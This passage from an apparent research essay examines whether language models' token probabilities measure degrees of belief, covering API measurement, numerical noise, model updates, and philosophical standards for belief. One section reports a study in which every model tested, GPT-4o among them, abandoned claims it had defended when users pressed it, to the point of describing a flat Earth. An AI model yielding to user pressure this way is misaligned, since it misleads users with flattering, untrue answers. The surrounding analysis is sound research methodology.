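In October 2026, OpenAI launched the Decisions API, which returns a judgement instead of text. According to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、判断処理に特化した「Decisions API」を一般提供 GPT-6 Lunaを基盤に高速化* (2026), GPT-6 Luna can return the probability that a statement is true, a choice from a list, or a score on a scale. Each request can contain up to 400 questions. OpenAI charges $0.10 per million input tokens and nothing for output.

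A researcher could submit a conversation to the Decisions API after every turn, each time with the same question about its subject. At 2,000 tokens per conversation, 10,000 measurements would cost about $2. But it isn't clear that the probability it returns is a token probability. *OpenAI lancia Decisions API* (2026) gives an example in which a complaint about a double charge is sent to the billing department with a probability of 0.95 and a separate confidence of 0.93. The model would also be judging a conversation it was given, not continuing its own side of one. Gemma's confidence depended on whether the prompt attributed an answer to Gemma or to another model, so judging a conversation and continuing it may give different results. At most, this method would measure GPT-6 Luna's judgement, not GPT-6 Astra's.

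### Noise between identical requests

Even when an interface returns log-probabilities, the same prompt may not give the same values twice. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. That order can depend on the batch size when a service processes requests from several users together. In bfloat16, the 16-bit format in which Karmakar and Chatterjee ran their models, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, but adding 1 + 1 first gives 258. Hardware usually adds in a more precise format and rounds afterwards, which makes the differences much smaller, but they can still accumulate over many layers.

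Rounding the final logits can also change the measured probability. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.125 apart. If the software stores the logits in this format, one rounding step in a single label's logit can change the log-odds by 0.125, enough to move a probability from 0.80 to 0.82.

The size of this noise depends on the model, hardware and software, so no single threshold suits every experiment. A researcher can measure it by sending the identical prompt repeatedly and calculating the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the log-odds. A shift between two single measurements then has to exceed

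$$1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times \sigma \approx 2.8\,\sigma$$

to stand out at the 95% level. If $\sigma$ were 0.05, the threshold would be 0.14, or a fall from 0.80 to about 0.78. Averaging $m$ measurements at each turn divides the threshold by $\sqrt{m}$, as long as their errors are independent. With a reasoning model, a tiny numerical difference can also change one early word and lead to a different chain. The final probability might then jump from 0.99 to 0.01, and the researcher is back to needing many samples.

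### Model updates

A model can also change while its name stays the same. OpenAI says it will regularly update the model behind the name "chat-latest", and it records updates in June, August and October 2026. On 25 September, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, it fixed a bug in how they encoded images and advised developers to rerun evaluations with image inputs. An experiment that began before one of these changes and ended after it would have compared two versions of a model, even though OpenAI made the change public.

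Dated versions reduce this risk. OpenAI lists them for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5, but lists only undated names for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. Researchers therefore can't request a version of GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 by date, though this doesn't mean that those models change often.

Repeating measurements won't average out the effect of an update, because an update can shift many answers in the same direction. It is safer to send the prompts for both turns close together and in random order, so that an update affects both about equally. Sending a fixed set of control prompts every day would help detect unannounced changes.

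Older results become impossible to check once the models are shut down. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues tested o1-preview with visible and hidden answers, and OpenAI set its shutdown for 28 July 2025. OpenAI set GPT-4's shutdown for 23 October 2026 and plans to shut down GPT-5.1, from which users obtained several alternatives per token, on 1 April 2027.

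## Whether a token probability can count as a degree of belief

Researchers who can read a model's token probabilities often treat them as what the model believes. *From Evidence to Belief*, for example, takes from Bayesian epistemology the idea that degrees of belief are probabilities, and looks for them in a model's confidence. The argument for doing this has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A degree of belief in a claim is a state that guides answers and other behaviour in line with how likely the believer takes the claim to be.
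2. The probabilities a language model gives to the possible answers about the claim play this role.
3. These probabilities therefore express the model's degree of belief in the claim.

Premise 1 defines belief by its function, so a computer could have beliefs, but some philosophers require more. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) argues that belief in its fullest sense requires the ability to check one's words against the world and correct them, which a simple chatbot can't do. Most of the models in experiments on position shifts only read and wrote text, so by that standard the argument fails for them.

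Most objections are to premise 2. Some evidence supports it: first-turn probabilities tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and the answers Gemma 3 12B gave up were mostly those in which it had the least confidence. But in two imaginary cases, the probability doesn't look like a degree of belief. In one, a system prompt tells a model to play someone who believes the Earth is flat, and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.98 when asked whether it is. In the other, a user asks for a colour at random and the model gives "Blue" a probability of 0.60.

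### Tokens and claims

A degree of belief is about a claim, which many different texts can express, whereas a token probability applies to one particular piece of text. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, therefore look for a "bridge principle" for deriving degrees of belief from token probabilities, using the claim that David Fincher directed *Fight Club* as their example.

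The simplest principle equates the model's degree of belief with the probability of "Yes" when someone asks whether Fincher directed the film. This leaves out "sure" and "absolutely", which also affirm the claim. A second principle adds up the probabilities of all the affirmative tokens, but some probability always goes to irrelevant words such as "triangle", so the affirmative and negative totals don't add up to 1. A third principle divides the affirmative total by the sum of the two totals, much like a normalised option probability. Keeling and Street reject this too, because it ignores words such as "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the claim.

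Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.70, "No" 0.10 and "probably" 0.12. Leaving out "probably" and normalising the other two gives a degree of belief of 0.88. Counting "probably" as a belief of 75% gives 0.86, and counting it as a full yes gives 0.89. The method hardly matters here, but if all the probability is on "probably", there is none on "Yes" or "No" to normalise. Listing the options in the prompt mostly avoids this problem, but it forces the model to choose one of them.

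An option probability could be a useful indicator of a model's degree of belief without equaling it, even if no exact bridge principle links the two. Keeling and Street would reply that nobody has explained why it should be a reliable indicator.

A user can also change every token probability by changing the sampling temperature, which presumably shouldn't change the model's beliefs. Keeling and Street suggest that a temperature of 1 is the least arbitrary choice, because developers normally train models at that value. But Kumaran and colleagues needed a much higher temperature to calibrate Gemma's answers. Treating the unscaled probability as Gemma's degree of belief would mean that Gemma is badly overconfident, while using the scaled probability would make the degree of belief depend on which questions the researchers used to fit the temperature.

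Keeling and Street conclude that models may have degrees of belief, but that the evidence is inconclusive and current methods might fail to measure them even if they exist.

### What is true and what someone would say

A language model learns to predict text, and how often people write something doesn't always match how often it is true. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) cites evidence that models are biased towards describing bananas as green. A likely reason is that people seldom bother to mention that a banana is yellow.

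Wagner and Abend's main example is a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model that continues a story about a toss should write "heads" as often as people do in such stories, which might be 80% of the time. A model that predicts the toss should always output "heads", because that gives it the best chance of being right. Only a model that reports the chance of heads needs to output "60%". Each model does its task correctly, but the token probability of "heads" would be 0.80 in the story and 1 in the prediction.

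Some researchers recommend asking the model to state a probability, which avoids confusing the frequency of a word with the chance of an event. But in Kumaran's experiment, when models answered without reasoning, their stated confidence was worse than the option probability at separating right answers from wrong ones.

A token probability can reflect a character's false belief. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* tested 41 open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Pythia and Qwen families on stories in which a character puts an object in a box and it is then moved to a basket. Each story stops before saying where he thinks the object is or where he looks for it. If he didn't see the move, "box" is still the right continuation. In 14 of the models, the log-odds of "box" over "basket" depended on whether he had seen the move. The best models favoured the right word in 74.5%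 of the stories, compared with about 83% for people. A high probability for "box" therefore does not show that the model represents the object as being in the box.

In the flat-Earth case, likewise, "Yes" has a probability of 0.98 because a believer would say yes. An obvious repair to premise 2 is to count only answers that the model gives as itself. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) denies that there are any such answers. It argues that a chatbot that says Paris is the capital of France is also playing a part, that of a helpful assistant, and that the underlying model has no authentic voice of its own.

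They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A chatbot agrees to think of an object and answers yes or no to each question. When the player gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the player regenerates this last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits just as well, because it had never settled on one. They argue that a conversation similarly narrows down the characters a model might be playing without fixing a single one.

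Even when a model is playing a role, a researcher can distinguish some cases by regenerating its reply. If the model is making something up, it gives many different answers. If it is playing an honest character but has wrong information in its weights, it keeps giving the same answer. A model whose training ended before the 2022 World Cup would consistently name France as the champions. The flat-Earth character would also answer consistently, so to distinguish it from an honest mistake, the researcher has to change the context as well. Without the instruction to play a believer, the probability of "Yes" should fall to almost 0, while the mistake about the World Cup should remain.

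Shanahan and colleagues discuss base models and say it is unclear how fine-tuning affects their account. A tuned chat model plays the assistant in nearly every conversation, so the assistant's answers may be much more stable than those of a character that exists for one chat. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, point out that a belief might belong to the base model, to one instance of it with a particular context, or to a persona. The flat-Earth persona could then have a degree of belief of 0.98 while the same model, as an assistant, has one near 0. Only the instance or the persona can change position within a conversation, because the model's weights stay the same.

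Predicting text doesn't rule out having beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare training to evolution, which selected people for reproduction but still produced people who track the truth, because doing so was useful. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, argue that we can explain a model's output by next-token prediction and also by belief, just as we can explain human behavior by both neuroscience and psychology. These arguments make it plausible that models track the truth internally, but they don't show that a particular output probability reflects what the model internally treats as true. It wouldn't, for example, when the model is writing the words of a character who believes the Earth is flat.

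When the model names a random colour, "Blue" isn't an answer about any claim, so premise 2 doesn't apply, just as it didn't apply to the choice between several correct primes. The researcher could ask the model about a related claim, that it will say "Blue", and how likely this is. If the model said 10%, its estimate of its own behaviour would be wrong, because the actual probability is 0.60.

### Standards for a belief

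Herrmann and Levinstein set out four standards that an internal state should at least roughly meet to count as a belief. They apply these standards to hidden-state probes because they doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs in a model, but the standards are also useful for judging token probabilities.

The first requirement is accuracy. On questions the model should be able to answer, its beliefs should mostly be true, since true beliefs are supposed to explain why it performs well. But accuracy isn't enough. Herrmann and Levinstein describe hidden-state probes that separated true sentences from false ones with over 80% accuracy. When the researchers added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had picked up some other pattern that matched truth in the original sentences.

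Coherence requires a belief to stay the same when the wording changes, and to be consistent with other beliefs. A researcher can test this without knowing the right answer. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of even and odd should add up to 1. If a model assigns "Yes" a probability of 0.70 when asked whether the number is even and 0.60 when asked whether it is odd, the two add up to 1.30, so at least one of them is not a degree of belief.

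Token probabilities often change with wording. Keeling and Street note that "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" can produce different values. Grzankowski and colleagues reply to this kind of objection by drawing a comparison with people. People readily answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, but nobody concludes from this mistake that they have no beliefs about Noah.

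Whether a token probability can count as a degree of belief depends partly on how much it changes with the wording of the prompt. Probabilities of 0.80 and 0.85 under two wordings could be slightly inaccurate measurements of one belief, but 0.30 and 0.85 could not. Kim and Kang found that sequence likelihood could change greatly with the prompt even when the answers stayed the same, which counts against treating it as a degree of belief.

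The third standard, uniformity, requires the same method of reading beliefs to work across subjects, so that a method tested on questions about cities can be trusted on questions about medicine. A temperature that calibrates a model's probabilities on trivia but not on mathematics would fail this standard. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a practical requirement, which better methods could make easier to meet.

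The fourth is use, meaning that if an internal state is a belief, changing it should change what the model does. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that recommends an umbrella for a rainy day. If a researcher alters the state that marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true, the model should recommend something else.

They leave open whether beliefs must also be stable over time. They say some beliefs should perhaps survive new information within a conversation, but consider the philosophy and the methods too unsettled to make stability a fifth standard.

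### Whether the probability governs later behaviour

A token probability is used only to choose the next token. Later steps can use that token and the activations that produced it, but they don't receive the probability. At most, then, the probability expresses a state that guides behaviour. Defending premise 2 requires showing that such a state exists and that the probability is a good measure of it.

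Smolin and Wilder provide evidence that the state exists. They gave models of varying ability 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. They asked for 16 outputs for each case, including probabilities, ratings, decisions and bets. They then inferred a single number $z$, between 0 and 1, from some of a model's outputs and used it to predict the others.

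For the most capable models, one number per case predicted the remaining outputs well, ranking pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time and explaining 60% to 90% of the variance. Using two numbers per case didn't noticeably improve the predictions. The predictions were much worse for less capable models, which matters because most work on token probabilities uses small models.

The prompts described the same decision in different ways. One told the model to act if the probability was above 33%, another said that a missed case was twice as bad as a false alarm, and a third offered an equivalent bet. Predictions for the most capable models remained accurate for a type of prompt that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting their equations. The equation for these decisions is

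$$\ln\frac{P(\text{act})}{1-P(\text{act})} = \alpha + \beta\left[\ln\frac{z}{1-z} - \ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}\right]$$

where $\tau$ is the probability above which the model should act, $\beta$ is how sharply it switches at that point, and $\alpha$ is a general readiness to act.

This equation also shows why the probability of a choice can differ from the degree of belief behind it. If $\alpha = 0$, $\beta = 4$ and the degree of belief is 0.60, the model acts with probability 0.99 at a threshold of one third and 0.84 at a threshold of one half, which is natural for a plain yes-or-no question. Smolin and Wilder found that stronger models came closer to switching abruptly at a threshold. The probability of a choice may therefore be further from the degree of belief in models that act more consistently on their beliefs.

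The study inferred $z$ from sampled outputs, not log-probabilities, so it doesn't test premise 2 directly. It does suggest a way to test it, which is to add the option probability as another measurement and check how well it predicts the decisions. Stated probabilities were fairly good measurements of $z$, especially in highly capable models. However, the method can't separate belief from role play, because a model that consistently played a flat-Earth believer would also be predictable from a single number.

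### Certain beliefs and core beliefs

Even if a token probability did express certainty, it would not measure a belief's centrality, meaning how much else depends on that belief. Someone could be equally certain that Madrid is the capital of Spain and that 2 + 2 = 4, but *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* treats the claim about Madrid as less central than 2 + 2 = 4, which all measurement and counting presuppose.

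According to the paper, a core belief should survive an argument that its holder can't answer, provided that the argument contains no evidence against the belief. The paper tested this by challenging five such claims in eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The user appealed to friendship or argued that a model trained on text can't verify anything for itself. Some newer models resisted the appeals to friendship, but every model could be made to abandon or suspend claims it had first defended.

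The scoring makes this result look stronger than it is. Each claim faced 20 challenges in one conversation, repeated in five separate runs. The paper counted suspending judgement as giving in, and recorded a failure at a turn if the model gave in there in any run. A model with only a 2% chance of giving in at each turn, independently of the others, would have an 87% chance of giving in at least once over the 100 turns.

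Researchers could test centrality more directly by measuring token probabilities for related claims along with the disputed one. Suppose a conversation lowers the probability a model gives to the claim that the Earth is round from 0.99 to 0.40, but the model still gives 0.99 to the claim that a ship can sail west and return from the east. The change in its answer about the Earth's shape would then be isolated, and may only be a concession to the user.

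Even if a model's related claims also changed, the model could still be pretending thoroughly. After agreeing that the Earth was flat, GPT-4o described a Sun circling overhead like a lamp. The paper compares this with the way human beliefs affect one another, but a novelist could write the same description without believing it. The paper excluded openly hypothetical replies and acknowledges that the others could still be pretence.

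### "Belief" as shorthand

We can avoid much of this dispute by using "belief" as shorthand for a stable disposition to answer questions about a claim in a certain way. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* takes a similar approach, looking only at whether a model endorses a claim, gives reasons for it and draws inferences from it.

Keeling and Street argue that when researchers say a model is confident that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, they usually mean more than that a certain token is likely to come next. A calibrated number isn't enough either, because many researchers hope to train honest models, and a model could be calibrated by imitating a well-calibrated person. This is a good argument about what researchers have meant, but they can still define "confidence" more modestly, as a token probability, if they accept the consequences. Under that definition, if a model states 90% confidence in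 an answer with a token probability of 0.40, we can conclude that two of its dispositions differ, but not that it is lying.

"Belief" here is shorthand for a model's stable disposition to answer a question about a claim. The flat-Earth answer depends on one instruction, so it isn't a stable disposition of the model in general, though it may be one of the model under that instruction. The preference for blue may be stable, but it isn't a disposition to answer a question about a claim. A position shift is then a change in how the model is disposed to answer, which a researcher can measure without deciding whether anything in the network is a belief in a fuller sense.

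Grzankowski and colleagues go a little further. They think ordinary talk of a model's beliefs and desires is reasonable unless there is evidence against it, because these states don't require anything as demanding as consciousness.

### Validity tests for opinions

Even with a modest definition of degree of belief, researchers need a way to tell good measurements from bad ones. Calibration helps for factual questions, but opinions and values have no right answers to calibrate against, so measuring them requires other tests.

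One condition for counting a token probability as a degree of belief is that it stays consistent when the statement is reworded, translated or reversed. Suppose a model agrees with "Zoos should be banned" with probability 0.80 and with "Zoos should be allowed" with probability 0.70. The log-odds are 1.39 for a ban and 0.85 against it. Half the difference, 0.27, is the model's position, equivalent to a probability of only 0.57 for a ban. Half the sum, 1.12, is its tendency to agree with any statement it is given. Such problems may be more common with opinions than with facts. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* cites work by Moore and colleagues in which models were reasonably consistent across wordings and languages on simple factual topics but less so on controversial ones.

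The probabilities should also match what the model writes when it answers freely. Researchers can check this by sampling replies and having people sort them by position without seeing the probabilities. Suppose a model gives supporting a ban a normalised probability of 0.90, but 60 of 100 free replies decline to take a side. Then at most 40 of the replies support the ban, and the 0.90 is a poor measure of how the model answers. Llama 2 7B's most probable label usually differed from its written answer on opinion questions, so this test would have ruled out reading its opinions from the first token.

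The most demanding test is whether the probabilities predict the model's behaviour. Researchers can adapt Smolin and Wilder's method for this, because it infers $z$ from a model's outputs without using the right answers. They could estimate a model's position on zoos from its answers to some questions, then use that estimate to predict how the model divides a city budget. To test a change of position, they could check whether the budget changes in the conversations where the log-odds changed. The budget may well not change in those conversations, since GPT-5's actions changed far more often than its stated opinions after web research. Opinions also lack the reported probabilities that fix the scale of $z$, so a difference between two values of $z$ would be easier to interpret than a single value.

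A model could pass the rewording and written-answer tests by predicting what most people think. Herrmann and Levinstein raise this problem for coherence, since a model's probabilities can be coherent whether they track what is true or what most Westerners believe. A researcher can check for this by asking the model both what it thinks and what most people think. If the two sets of probabilities are the same on every question, and move together when a user argues for one side, the measurement gives no reason to attribute the opinion to the model.
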